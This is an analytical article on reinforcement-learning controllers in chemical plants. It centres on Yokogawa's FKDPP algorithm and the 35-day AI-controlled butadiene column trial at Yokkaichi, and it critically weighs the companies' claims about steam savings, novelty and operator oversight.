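The first test involved interactions of this kind. NAIST's 2018 announcement of the algorithm, *プラントの自動最適化運転に活用可能な強化学習技術を開発*, describes four valves that affect one another. Valves with separate scores can still respond to each other's effects once those appear in the measurements, and the developers drew on Yokogawa's knowledge of which control loops depend on which. Another remedy is to let the separate policies communicate. *Local control is all you need* reports that local policies scored better and learned faster than its baselines when they shared their actions and passed messages, both on robotic tasks and on a vinyl acetate plant.

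### Three tests of three versions

Yokogawa's 2022 release on the Yokkaichi trial lists three earlier experiments that advanced the algorithm "from a theory to a technology suitable for practical use". Only the earliest used FKDPP under that name.

The developers presented that experiment at an IEEE conference on automation in August 2018. It used a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate monomer, an ingredient of paints and glues, from ethylene, oxygen and acetic acid, then separates the product and recycles the unreacted materials. Researchers often use this process as a benchmark because it combines many common types of equipment. Yokogawa (2018) reported, without giving figures, that FKDPP controlled four valves of the distillation section at once and achieved operation "far beyond" what conventional control or manual operation could do.

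Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*, extended the work to the whole plant, again in a simulator. Their algorithm, Factorial Fast-food Dynamic Policy Programming, uses an approximation of the kernel that needs less computation. It learned a stable policy that raised output and performed comparably to a state-of-the-art model-based controller. This result is more modest than the one in the 2018 announcement but probably more informative, because the algorithm was compared with a stronger controller.

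The remaining experiment, which Yokogawa dates to 2019, used real water. The published account appears to be *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control* (Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara, 2020). A pump lifts water to the top of three tanks, and the water runs down through the other two. The controller adjusts a valve on the flow into the top tank to keep the level in the bottom tank at 30%. Each adjustment takes time to affect the bottom tank, which makes the rig hard to run by hand.

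The algorithm was plain KDPP, since with one valve there was nothing to factorise. It received the three tank levels, two flows and the valve opening. Every two seconds it changed the opening by −3, −1, 0, 1 or 3 points, so it had direct control over the valve's full travel but could move it only 3 points at a time. The reward was

$$R = 0.1 \times \left(30 - |\text{level} - 30|\right)$$

which gives 3 at the target and 0 for an empty tank. Each trial began with the bottom tank empty and lasted 200 moves. After 30 trials, or about four hours, training stopped. The team repeated the whole exercise ten times with one reading of the instruments per move, and ten times with four.

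| Controller | Time to settle within ±5% of target | Average level afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 208 seconds | 29.96% |
| KDPP, one reading per move | Did not settle | 26.56% ± 11.95 |
| KDPP, four readings per move | 82 seconds | 31.36% ± 1.49 |

The successful version opened the valve fully at the start and began closing it before the level reached 30%, so the tank filled quickly with almost no overshoot. The version with one reading per move probably failed because a single reading does not show how fast the levels are changing. Reinforcement learning assumes that the current state contains everything needed to predict the next one, and four readings come closer to meeting that assumption.

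Once the level had settled, PID kept it an average of 0.04 percentage points from the target, compared with 1.36 for the AI. The reward gave the AI little incentive to get closer, because a level of 31.36% still earns 2.86 out of 3.

The PID loop was also a fairly weak baseline. Takami and colleagues tuned it by a method from 1942 that tends to produce overshoot, and it used only the level in the bottom tank, while the AI also received the levels in the tanks above. An engineer could have given a conventional scheme the same information through cascade or feedforward control. It is impressive that a learned controller outperformed a basic loop on real equipment after four hours of training, but a better conventional design might have closed much of the gap.

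Yokogawa (2023) reports a later laboratory test in which FKDPP brought an experimental furnace to a steady temperature in about 10 minutes, compared with 30 for PID. The same caution applies here, because the PID controller had tuned itself automatically, whereas plants with a demanding loop would normally have an engineer tune it.

### What "30 trials" counts

Yokogawa's staff often say the algorithm needs about 30 trials. Donepudi and colleagues give this figure for simulated distillation and decantation (the separation of liquids that do not mix). In Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, Yokogawa vice president Kenji Hasegawa writes that most applications reach stable operation "in as few as 30 cycles".

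The water rig results support the figure, but the figure leaves out how long the trials take. Thirty trials of 200 moves each require 6,000 valve movements. On a column where each move took five minutes, that would take three weeks, and the plant would have to start from a disturbed condition 30 times. No operator would agree to that, so even an algorithm that learns quickly needs a simulator.

The count of 30 trials also excludes the work of finding settings that make them succeed. On the rig, 30 trials failed with one way of reading the instruments and succeeded with another. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* acknowledges that "a great portion of time" in setting up such an algorithm is spent on such adjustment. It proposes a version of the factorial method that keeps improving even with poorly chosen parameters, and tests it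 on the vinyl acetate simulator.

A plant manager will care more about the length of the project. In Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), a podcast interview, Yokogawa's Karthik Gopalakrishnan says deployment typically takes one to two years, mostly because of testing and validation. Donepudi and colleagues say that APC takes seven to eight months to implement. The two figures may not cover the same work, but neither is evidence that fast learning shortens the project.

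### Against model predictive control

The natural rival for a controller that reads many instruments and plans ahead is model predictive control rather than PID.

*PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024) provides a set of simulated processes for such comparisons, including a stirred reactor, a multistage extraction unit and a crystalliser. It compares three widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, though not FKDPP, with a nonlinear predictive controller that plans with the simulator's own equations. The learned policies performed worse than the controller. Both methods had an unrealistic advantage, because the controller had a perfect model, which no real plant could supply, and the learned policies were tested in the same simulator they trained in. The comparison shows how well each method solves a known problem but gives little evidence of how either copes with a wrong model.

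Zhu, Castillo and colleagues (2022) reported results more favourable to reinforcement learning in *Benchmark study of reinforcement learning in controlling and optimizing batch processes*. On a simulated bioreactor and a simulated industrial polyol process, reinforcement learning performed about as well as predictive control and needed less computing during operation. Results seem to depend heavily on the process and on the effort put into each controller. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists similar comparisons in fields including power systems, greenhouses and drone racing, and classifies ways to combine the two methods.

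A predictive controller solves an optimisation problem at every step, which may take too long if the process is highly nonlinear or has valves that can only be open or shut. Reinforcement learning does this computation in advance, during training, so the finished policy needs only a quick calculation at each step. Reinforcement learning can also use a commercial simulator whose equations the vendor keeps private, because it only has to send inputs and read outputs. A predictive controller generally needs the equations or a substitute for them.

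Predictive control handles limits better than reinforcement learning does. Engineers write "level below 90%" directly into the calculation, and if they change 90 to 85, the next calculation uses the new figure. A learned policy absorbs the limit over thousands of training updates and doesn't store it as a number, so changing the limit may require retraining. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) still calls hard constraints "a major challenge" for reinforcement learning in process control. It uses the software to optimise an operating recipe, which people can read, rather than to learn a policy from scratch.

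Zhu, Cui and colleagues' algorithm learned by running a detailed model of the plant over and over. They write that it succeeded "without any knowledge of the model", which is true of the algorithm itself, and advocates of reinforcement learning often say that the method needs no model. But such a simulator provides much of what predictive control needs, and a company without one must build it for either method. The case for reinforcement learning is stronger where a model exists but is too complicated to optimise in real time.

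### From the simulator to the plant

In the three tests of the Yokogawa and NAIST algorithms, the vinyl acetate policies were trained and run in simulation, and the water-rig policy was trained and run on the rig. Unlike these policies, the controller for the Yokkaichi column had to move from a simulator to a plant.

Every simulator simplifies the plant it models. *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima* (2026), which examines how data-driven models can fail in optimisation, uses a vinyl acetate model in which acetic acid, water and product condense completely, so no product returns to the reactor. This assumption is reasonable for studying the economics of steady operation, but a controller trained on the model would have no data from a condenser that lets some product through.

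Training also tends to move a policy towards conditions where the simulator is wrong. If the model understates how much liquid the column loses when it runs hot, running hot will earn a high reward, and the policy will learn to do it. Integral action in a PID loop corrects many such errors, but a learned policy corrects them only if its design and training lead it to.

Some simulators are built with machine learning. Donepudi and colleagues describe using deep learning to build a simulator from two years of plant history, then training FKDPP in it. This avoids writing equations, but plant history includes the operators' reactions. If they always open the outlet valve when the level rises, the records show open valves alongside high levels, and a model carelessly trained on them could predict that opening the valve raises the level. The records also contain few accidents, since operators work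 to prevent them.

Gopalakrishnan says the technology avoids "overdependency on simulator accuracy". One way to check this claim would be to train a policy in one simulator and run it in another with altered valves, feeds and heat losses.

In *Controlling the Production Load of a Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant*, Hashimoto, Onishi and colleagues show how much the range of training conditions matters. The researchers, from NEC, the University of Tokyo and a national research institute, used a different algorithm from Yokogawa's, with a neural network. Their simulated plant had 109 sensors and 26 PID loops. The AI could change the setpoints of two loops, or three when it rained, and acted every half hour for up to 30 simulated hours. It received a reward of 1 when production was within 1% of the target level and 0 otherwise.

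In steady weather, the policy scored well early in training and then deteriorated badly. Every run had started from the same condition, and Hashimoto and colleagues think the policy had fitted too closely to a small set of situations. When they added random rain, which cools the equipment, training became stable. Without being told to, the policy learned to send more steam to the column when rain began, as the simulator's manual recommends.

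*Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (2022) describes the general technique of domain randomisation, which randomly varies conditions such as air temperature and feed composition during training. This prepares a policy for the variations that engineers thought to include. Hashimoto and colleagues say that handling sudden pressure changes and sensor trouble still needs work, and they expect disturbances absent from training to be much harder to handle.

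A kernel method has its own difficulty with unfamiliar states. With a bell-shaped kernel, a state unlike any in training has a similarity near zero to every training state. The preferences for all actions are then nearly equal, so the policy has almost no basis for choosing between opening and closing the valve.

Sensor faults can cause trouble even in familiar conditions. If the level sensor on the water rig stuck at 30%, the AI would calculate that the level was on target and leave the valve alone while the tank overflowed. A PID loop would do no better. Because the AI reads more instruments than a PID loop, it has more chances to receive a false value, but with suitable training it could also detect when one reading disagrees with the rest. Dogru's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning-based Process Control Under Sensory Uncertainty*, covers learned control under such conditions.

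### Keeping a learned policy within limits

The simplest method is to subtract a penalty from the reward when a variable leaves its permitted range. Gopalakrishnan describes FKDPP's "punishment" this way. Hashimoto and colleagues ended a run as soon as it broke a safety criterion, so the policy lost all the rewards it might still have earned. Both methods discourage violations without ruling them out, and training may still produce a policy that runs a small risk of one if the other rewards are high enough. Lagrangian methods raise the penalty during training for as long as violations remain too frequent, so engineers do not have to guess its size.

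A more exact approach sets a permitted probability of violation. In the version that Bloor and colleagues write out, each limit must hold at each step with probability of at least 1 − *α*. This is weaker than it sounds. If *α* is 1% and the steps are independent, a run of 60 steps has a 45% chance of at least one violation:

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.45

To keep the risk over a whole run to 1%, engineers could set *α* at about 0.017% per step. They can also tighten the limit, for example by training the policy to stay below 85% when the true maximum is 90%. Bloor and colleagues cite an algorithm by Petsagkourakis and colleagues that guarantees, with high probability, that the process stays within all its limits throughout a run.

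The probabilities in these guarantees come from the model. They are valid for the plant only if the disturbances in training have the same range and frequency as those in the plant, and if the measurements describe the plant's true state. For example, if the simulator does not include heavy rain, a 99% guarantee does not apply when it rains heavily.

Other methods restrict the form of the policy. Lawrence and colleagues, whose work Bloor and colleagues also describe, used reinforcement learning only to set the parameters of a PID controller. The resulting controller runs on existing hardware, and a control engineer can read it. Hashimoto and colleagues penalised large differences between consecutive actions, which made the control signal smoother and easier for operators to follow.

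Engineers can also clip a policy's output, so that a valve opening of 70% is reduced to a limit of 50%. This limit holds regardless of what the policy has learned or how poor the simulator was, and clipping is the only one of these methods that requires no assumption about the process. However, it limits only the valve opening, so the level will still rise if the column requires a wider one.

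## The 35-day trial at a butadiene column in Yokkaichi

Yokogawa took its controller from a simulator to a working plant, where it adjusted two valves on one distillation column in Yokkaichi, a port city in central Japan. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for the synthetic rubber in tyres, seals and hoses. It belonged to the materials company JSR, which sold its rubber business to the oil company ENEOS in April 2022, so later accounts name the owner as ENEOS Materials.

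### Two valves and two sources of heat

Butadiene boils at almost the same temperature as the substances JSR removes from it, so small changes in the column can spoil the product. A reboiler, a heat exchanger that boils liquid at the foot of the column, supplies the heat for the separation. Some of it is waste heat from other processes, which is nearly free but varies in supply, and the rest comes from steam. Koul (2022), in *AI driven solution for chemical plants is highly safe and efficacious*, reports that, according to Hiroaki Kanokogi of Yokogawa, a plant risks making product outside the specification if it relies on waste heat but saves nothing if it relies on ordinary energy.

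More heat also boils off more liquid, so the level at the bottom falls, and when the supply of waste heat drops, the level rises. Rain or snow upsets the same balance by cooling the outdoor equipment. Operators had to judge level, purity and steam use together while working two valves on the reboiler, presumably one for each source of heat. They adjusted the valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), a Yokogawa-sponsored report of a talk by Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials.

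JSR had already tried to automate the job with PID control and APC. In March 2022 it told a safety council at Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) that both had failed because of outside disturbances and swings in the recovered heat. METI's minutes of that meeting are the most candid account of the trial, but they do not describe the control schemes JSR tried. One obvious option was feedforward control that raised the steam as soon as the waste heat dropped. Outsiders don't know whether JSR tried this, so they cannot tell whether conventional control in general is unable to run the column or only the versions JSR built.

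Sakura says the team avoided processes where PID and APC worked well. It wanted one that still needed frequent operator actions, had useful data and offered a worthwhile gain in stability, quality or energy. This was a sensible way to choose a trial, but it means the results come from a process that had been controlled manually by an operator with many other tasks.

### From the simulator to the valves

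In 2020 Keiichiro Kobuchi of Yokogawa proposed the trial to Masataka Masutani, JSR's head of production technology. METI subsidised it, and work began that August. In Yokogawa's customer story *"A world's first" is now routine*, the plant's staff recall that because of the pandemic the two teams worked through weekly online meetings and didn't meet in person until the final debriefing.

The engineers built a simulated column from the plant's design data and checked it against operating records. The simulator could fit a month of learning into a day. They repeated the training several times and kept the policy that compared best with past data. If Yokogawa's usual figure of about 30 trials describes the same training, each trial covered roughly one simulated day.

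JSR then installed the AI system at the plant without connecting its output to the valves. The team fed it live measurements and two years of past data to see what it would have done. According to Yokogawa, their checks included how the AI would have responded to problems, whether its control was stable and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. If the model's behaviour was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear, the team retrained the model.

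Checks of this kind can catch an absurd instruction, but they cannot show what effect the AI's own moves would have had. The records contain the level that followed the operator's valve opening. If the AI had chosen a different opening, the resulting level would have been different, and only the simulator or the real column could show what it would have been.

In the next stage, operators at the real column read the AI's valve openings and entered them into the DCS by hand. JSR told METI that this stage lasted three months, but Sakura's talk gives six. Three is probably the better figure because the minutes recording it date from a month after the trial, although six may include time spent on revisions.

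Product quality varied too much and the level at the bottom of the column fluctuated, problems that had not appeared in the simulator or in two years of records. The engineers analysed the model's behaviour and changed the model until the column ran more steadily. Even with the steadiest version, one variable, which the minutes do not name, was at times higher than under the operators' control, and this continued when the AI took over the valves. JSR judged the deviation harmless to quality.

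The strongest evidence in this case for staging a trial is that a policy that had passed every test on a computer still needed changes at the plant. During those months, an operator could decline any value that looked wrong.

Direct control began on 17 January 2022 and ended after 840 hours, on 21 February, when the plant stopped for its annual maintenance. According to Chemical Processing, the partners had agreed beforehand that success meant at least 30 days entirely under the AI's control before a scheduled shutdown. JSR reported that nobody touched the two valves during the run and that the product met its specification and went to customers. Operators would otherwise have adjusted the valves about 3,360 times, once every 15 minutes.

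### What the AI could change, and how far

The AI controlled two valve openings on one column for 35 days, although Yokogawa announced in its headline that AI had controlled "a chemical plant". The production units that Kano and Ogawa counted at Mizushima average about 209 control loops each, so two valves would be about 1% of the loops in such a unit. The valves were important because they affected the level, the purity and the energy bill, but the rest of the plant ran without the AI.

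The AI directly controlled both. JSR told METI that the AI itself gave the orders to open and close the valves, and Yokogawa's claim to a world first depends on this. Donepudi and colleagues, writing three years later, describe the AI as making "setpoint adjustments" on this column. JSR's description is more specific and closer to the event, and it is consistent with operators having previously chosen the valve openings themselves.

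Sakura says "rule-based limits" constrained the AI, which suggests that software checked or clipped its output. Neither company appears to have published the limits or how often the AI acts, so how far and how fast it could move the valves is unknown. Sakura's description would fit a limit of either 2 or 40 points per move, which would give the AI very different amounts of control over a reboiler.

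Plant staff gave the only number available, saying that the model they use operates within plus or minus 5% of the target level and that they would like to reach about 2%. This band does not restrict the valves, which the AI may need to move a long way to keep the level inside it. It is unclear whether the 5% is a share of the target or of the instrument's scale. With a target of 50%, the first would mean a range of 47.5% to 52.5% and the second 45% to 55%. The staff were describing the model in use when Yokogawa interviewed them, so the level may have varied more during the 35-day trial.

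The trial ran for five weeks in winter and ended at a planned shutdown. None of the accounts describes the AI starting the column up or shutting it down, and the companies have not listed the conditions in which operators must switch the AI off. Kanokogi told reporters after the trial that in disturbances "humans are still very important", which is hard to reconcile with the announcement that the AI coped with sudden changes in temperature from rain and snow. Kanokogi may have been talking about chemical plants in general.

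### What could override it

The plant kept its existing alarms, interlocks and other safety functions, which could act whether operators or the AI controlled the valves. JSR assessed the safety of this setup, and the two companies planned how to respond if the AI system malfunctioned. Interlocks and safety systems protect against dangerous conditions, but a controller can make poor product or waste steam for hours without triggering them.

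Staff say they can simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation if things go wrong. At this column, that meant manual control, because the DCS had no satisfactory automatic loop for the two valves. An operator would again have to choose the valve openings and enter them about every 15 minutes.

There was no control loop to carry on by itself, so someone had to notice the problem, stop the AI and take over a job that needs experience. In February 2022, the operators had last done that job a few weeks earlier. An operator who joined in 2024 may never have done it for a full shift, and the companies have not described how newer operators practise.

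The plan for malfunctions would also have to cover the time before anyone reacts. If the AI's signal is lost, the valves might hold their last position or move to a preset one. The published accounts do not specify which the plant uses.

### Operators telephoned to ask whether they could stop it

One of the plant's staff recalls "several calls on my cell phone" during the 35 days, from operators asking whether it was all right to stop the AI. The staff member says the operators were a little nervous because the AI could do things with the valves that they had not thought of.

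Staff say that the AI can operate the two valves at the same time, which a person cannot, so some of its combinations of valve openings would have been new even to people who had run the column for years. Unfamiliar combinations are difficult to judge from a control room because good control and the beginning of a fault can look alike until the level responds.

The months of entering values by hand had not fully prepared the operators for direct control, under which the valve moved before they saw the new value. Previously, they saw each value before it reached the valve and could reject it.

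Officially, operators could stop the AI. The calls suggest that at least some of them felt they should ask first, and the trial's design gave them a reason to. The partners needed 30 days wholly under AI control, so an operator who switched it off on day 20 would have ended the attempt, with no time for another before the upcoming shutdown. No account mentions pressure of this kind, and the operators may only have wanted a second opinion. Either way, calling first delays a stop, so anyone copying the arrangement would do well to tell operators in writing that they can stop the AI without permission.

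Nobody seems to have stopped the AI, as ENEOS Materials reports no manual takeover in the 840 hours. The interview leaves out how many calls the operators made and when, what the column was doing at the time and what answers they received. Without those details, readers can't tell whether the operators were reacting to sound but unusual moves or to real trouble that the AI then corrected.

In the same interview, staff say they had "no worries at all" about AI controlling the plant and put its reliability at 100%. They add that operators are now comfortable leaving the valves to the AI, and that people can learn new techniques by watching it. The interview is marketing material, which makes the story about the telephone calls more credible, since that story doesn't help sell the AI.

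### A revised model and a year of running

After the maintenance shutdown, a new version of the model went into service in April 2022. Yokogawa had modified it using data on how the AI behaved in operation and analyses that the plant supplied. According to the customer story, it was more stable than the version that ran for 35 days.

METI's *スマート保安官民協議会高圧ガス保安部会（第 4 回） 議事録* (2023), the minutes of the council's next annual meeting, gives the fullest figure for the following year. ENEOS Materials reported that the AI had operated more than 95% of the time, despite a temporary stop to replace the model. Over 365 days, that would leave up to 18 days without it. The company did not explain whether the calculation counts the maintenance shutdown, or whether anything besides the model replacement caused a stop.

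On 30 March 2023 the companies announced that ENEOS Materials would formally adopt the system. Yokogawa (2023) reports that by then the AI had handled a difference of about 40°C between summer and winter temperatures, and Sakura adds that the composition of the feed changed daily. These conditions tested the system harder than the five-week winter trial did, so the year of operation is better evidence.

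The accounts disagree on whether the same AI model stayed in use after the shutdown. The adoption announcement says the model could still be used although maintenance had modified the plant, and presents this as a sign of robustness. Donepudi and colleagues also write that the model resumed without retraining. But the customer story describes a new version from April, and the METI minutes mention a model exchange after the restart.

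Both versions can be true if the old model ran for a while after the restart and was then replaced by the new one. The old model would then have controlled the modified plant for a few weeks at most, since the trial ended only ten weeks before the end of April and the shutdown took up some of that time. JSR told METI in late March 2022 that it still had to find out how much changes in equipment would affect the model. Stronger support for robustness comes from Sakura's more recent statement that the AI has now been in routine production for over four years, through regular shutdowns, without problems caused by the model.

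The AI's long service is also evidence in its favour, and a press release cannot easily exaggerate it. A plant manager who found the AI troublesome could have gone back to manual control at any time. ENEOS Materials instead started a second AI control project and was preparing the training data by February 2024, according to its progress report to METI. Staff at the column would like to try the method next on polymerisation, the step that turns butadiene into rubber, and they expect it to be difficult.

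The plant's staff say that holding the level within 2% would reduce the operators' workload further, so the operators must still have some work to do on the column. But Hiroshi Tanoguchi, a Yokogawa vice president, claims in Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023) that after the AI took over "the operator did not need to do anything".

### What the 40% refers to

The best-known result is that the AI reduced steam consumption and carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control. A footnote in the adoption announcement defines the baseline as the steam "previously used to maintain the liquid level" and the corresponding emissions, so the emissions figure follows from the steam figure.

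This baseline may be smaller than the column's total steam use. Donepudi and colleagues apply the 40% to steam consumption "for the controlled column", while the footnote applies it only to steam used to maintain the level. If, for illustration, the column used 10 tonnes of steam an hour, 4 of them to maintain the level, the AI would save 1.6 tonnes an hour (16% of the column's steam) under the footnote's definition and 4 tonnes under the broader one. The two agree only if all the column's steam counts as steam for maintaining the level. That is possible at a column where the reboiler controls the level, but the companies have not confirmed it. Neither definition covers the steam use of the whole plant.

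The companies have not published the saving in tonnes or the dates of the comparison period. Steam use depends on how much feed the column processes, how cold the weather is and how much waste heat the neighbouring units supply. The plant could have separated the AI's contribution from these factors by comparing months with similar weather and production, or by alternating weeks of AI and manual control, but no account mentions either method.

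Manual control is also an easy baseline to beat. An operator who returns to the valves every 15 minutes would be wise to heat the column slightly more than necessary, so that a drop in waste heat does not upset it before the next visit. A controller that acts more often can work with less margin and so use less steam. Ordinary automatic control might save some of the same steam, if an engineer could make it work.

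Even so, the AI probably saved a substantial amount of steam. A 40% difference over most of a year is large for weather or production to explain, and the mechanism is plausible. The exact saving, and how much of it needed reinforcement learning, remain uncertain.

### The missing records

The companies also stress that the AI made no product outside the specification. But Yokogawa's Kenji Hasegawa writes in Chemical Processing that the column had already made good product most of the time under manual control, apart from occasional brief upsets. Quality during the trial equalled that of average periods of normal operation.

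Nobody has published how frequent the upsets were. If they struck at random about once every 30 days, manual control would have had a 31% chance of getting through 35 days without one:

$$e^{-35/30} \approx 0.31$$

If upsets came every 10 days on average, the chance of 35 days without one would be only 3%, so the trial would be good evidence of an improvement. It would mean little if upsets were much rarer. The following year is more persuasive in either case, if it was equally free of upsets. Yokogawa reports no problems in that year but does not give a count of upsets before and after.

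All the performance figures come from the companies. The METI minutes record what JSR and ENEOS Materials told the ministry, but do not show that officials checked it. Neither company appears to have released data from a matched comparison period, a log of the times operators overrode the AI, or a list of its faults. The operating rate of more than 95% is the closest substitute for these.

Yokogawa says it also verified the model with reference to METI's guidelines on the reliability of AI in plants. Kobuchi and Masutani, who set up the trial, had both served on the committee that wrote the guidelines. They would have known better than most how to apply them, but an assessment by someone outside the two companies would have been more convincing.

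### Did it learn while running the column?

There is strong evidence that the controller in Yokkaichi does not keep changing its own control rule as it runs. Readers could easily conclude otherwise because Donepudi and colleagues compare the algorithm to an experienced engineer who never sleeps and is "constantly learning".

JSR told METI that the AI did not need to learn at the plant, and gave safety as a reason for training it on a simulator. Donepudi and colleagues' diagram of the process shows the model being trained at a Yokogawa office and then deployed at the customer's site. They also count it as an advantage that the model needed no retraining after the shutdown, which suggests that it did not retrain itself continuously.

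The way the plant handles new versions supports the same conclusion. Engineers revised the model with plant data, then stopped the AI to install the new version. Staff say they can go straight back to the present model if the next one does not work. If the controller rewrote itself during every shift, they could promise this only if they had saved earlier copies.

The controller learned on a simulator, ran as a fixed policy and improved when people replaced that policy. Like a PID loop, a fixed policy reads new measurements and chooses new valve openings without changing the rule that connects them, so "adapting in real time" describes it fairly but "constantly learning" does not.

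Operators spent three months checking the model's behaviour, and those checks remain relevant as long as the model stays the same. But a fixed policy cannot adjust its rule as equipment ages or the feed changes beyond what training covered, so someone has to notice when its performance slips.

Yokogawa defines industrial autonomy by the capacity to learn and adapt, but its leading example, the Yokkaichi controller, does not learn in service. The controller better fits the company's separate definition of autonomous control AI, which must work out the best control method independently and cope "to a certain extent" with situations it has not met before. Under that definition, the learning can happen before the controller enters service.

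### Two claims to be first

Yokogawa based its 2022 claim of novelty on its own survey, made that February, of AI that directly changes the manipulated variable in a chemical plant. That definition excludes systems that suggest values or write setpoints, however long they have run. Direct control alone was not new, since computers were already controlling valves directly in 1962.

The claim that the Yokkaichi trial was the first of its kind is open to challenge, since ENEOS had reported automatic AI control of a butadiene unit at Kawasaki in February 2021, according to METI's minutes from that March. Sakura now describes Yokkaichi more cautiously as the first reported case of AI directly controlling outputs in a chemical plant. The trial's 35-day length is easier to defend as an achievement than its being first.

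The narrower claim in the 2023 announcement was that this was the first formal adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant. That claim was based on a search of public sources by the research firm IoT Analytics, and the search would have missed any company that was already using such a controller but hadn't announced it.

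## AI control in other working plants since 2021

The AI at Yokkaichi controls two valves on one column. By January 2024, ENEOS, whose subsidiary owns that column, was using a different AI to adjust 13 valves at once on a crude oil unit at Kawasaki, near Tokyo. Aramco, the Saudi oil company, has since deployed several learned controllers at a gas plant. Honeywell has tested software designed to deal with problems before an alarm sounds at a petrochemical site in Abu Dhabi.

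Nearly all the evidence comes from the companies' own announcements. The companies usually state which part of a plant the AI runs, but seldom how far it may move a valve or what takes over when the AI stops.

### Two refinery units at Kawasaki

ENEOS built its system with Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company. They began in 2019 because they were concerned that the operators who could run petrochemical units by hand were ageing and would be hard to replace. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant* (2021) reports a trial in which the AI ran a butadiene extraction unit for two consecutive days. It monitored 25 important factors, including temperatures, pressures, flows and product properties, and adjusted 12 valves.

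A two-day trial can show whether software can hold a unit steady, but it is too short to include much variation in weather or many changes of feed. After repeated tests, ENEOS and Preferred Networks began continuous operation in January 2023. By then the AI was using 363 sensors to follow 13 key factors and was adjusting 9 valves, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023).

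On these counts, the AI has less authority in daily service than it had in the trial. The announcements don't explain the change. The companies may have returned valves to operators where the AI gained little or behaved badly, or they may have counted differently. A list of any valves that went back to operators would show other plants where the method struggles.

In a single-sentence description of the method, Preferred Networks says the AI predicts future sensor values and the valve movements the unit will need. It bases these predictions on past data about how readings and valve movements are related, supplemented with simulated data. In one example, shown in a chart from the trial, the AI forecast that a product property would exceed its upper limit without intervention, and made an adjustment that kept the property within range.

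Suppose an impurity is at 92 parts per million, the limit is 100, and the model forecasts 104 in an hour if the valves stay where they are. If the model also predicts that opening a steam valve by one point lowers that figure by 3, the AI can open the valve by 2 points long before the impurity reaches the limit, which brings the forecast down to 98.

Used this way, the system would work much like a predictive controller, except that its model comes from operating history and simulation rather than from test moves on the plant.

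It is less clear how the AI turns a forecast into a valve movement. It may try out possible moves on the forecasting model and pick the best, as in the example. Or it may have learned which moves operators made in similar conditions. An AI that copies operators could make every shift as good as the best one, but it would struggle to do better than that. This would still give the companies much of what they want, which they describe as operation that does not depend on technicians' varying skills. An AI that searches for moves could do better than the best shift, but it would rely on forecasts of the effects of moves that nobody had tried.

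The crude oil unit is a larger control task. An atmospheric distillation unit is the first stage of a refinery, and it heats crude oil and separates it into streams such as naphtha, kerosene and diesel. Crudes contain different proportions of these streams, so when the refinery switches crudes, the temperatures and flows that suited the old one can put the new products outside their specifications. ENEOS (2024) announced that an AI had been running this unit continuously since January 2024, and that it handled crude switches and changes in throughput. The AI uses data from 930 sensors, monitors 24 key factors and adjusts 13 valves.

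At steady state, 13 valves can hold at most 13 independent quantities at exact targets. Unless ordinary control loops handle some of the 24 factors, the AI has to let at least 11 of them move within permitted ranges and trade one off against another whenever several approach their limits together. Operators take years to learn to make these trade-offs.

If each of the 930 sensors developed a fault once in ten years, the plant would have 93 faults a year, or nearly two a week. An AI in continuous service must therefore have received many false readings. The announcements do not explain whether the AI recognises them or whether operators step in.

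The releases also leave some doubt about whether the AI controls the valves directly. Both say that it adjusts valves, which suggests direct control. On a large distillation unit, however, many valves belong to flow loops, and people may speak of adjusting a valve when they change the loop's setpoint. If the AI froze, 13 loops would keep regulating flow on their own, whereas 13 directly controlled valves would stay where they were.

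ENEOS, citing the consulting firm Globe-ing, describes the crude unit's AI as the first in the world to run such a unit continuously. Refineries have run predictive controllers on crude units for decades, so the claim holds only if those controllers don't count as AI. ENEOS reports better stability and efficiency than under manual operation but gives no figures. A comparison with a well-tuned predictive controller would have been far more informative, because another refinery would be replacing such a controller or choosing between it and the AI.

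The strongest point in the system's favour is that ENEOS kept it. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists both units as in regular AI operation. The companies announced the butadiene system seven months after starting it up and the crude system four months after, so they had some time to find out whether each one worked. Unlike ENEOS Materials at Yokkaichi, they do not say what share of the time the AI was switched on.

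### Several agents at the Fadhili gas plant

Raw natural gas often contains carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide, which is poisonous and corrosive. An acid gas removal unit removes both with a solution of amine, a chemical that binds them. The gas rises through one column while the amine solution flows down. The used solution goes to a second column, where heat from steam drives off the acid gases. Pumps then return the solution to the first column.

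If the plant circulates too little amine, or heats it too little, hydrogen sulphide stays in the product. Circulating or heating it too much wastes steam and power. Hot weather changes how much of each is needed, because warm amine absorbs less.

Yokogawa (2025) announced in October 2025 that several coordinated AI agents "directly and autonomously control" acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. Each agent is a learned controller that handles part of the job, and the agents use FKDPP, the same algorithm as the Yokkaichi column. The wording suggests that they control valves directly, but Yokogawa did not list the valves or give the number of agents in the release.

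The agents need to coordinate because they share one stream of amine. Suppose the product gas may contain at most 4 parts per million of hydrogen sulphide and now contains 2.5. One agent could save pumping power by circulating less amine, and another could save steam by heating the amine less. Each change would add 1 part per million. Either change alone would keep the gas within its limit, at 3.5, but both together would raise the level to 4.5.

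Yokogawa trained and evaluated the agents on a simulator, then introduced them section by section in three phases until they controlled the core of the process. Working in phases lets engineers test one section while the rest of the unit runs as before. They cannot see how two agents affect each other until both are running, so the last phase was probably the most demanding. The release does not describe what happened in each phase or how long it lasted.

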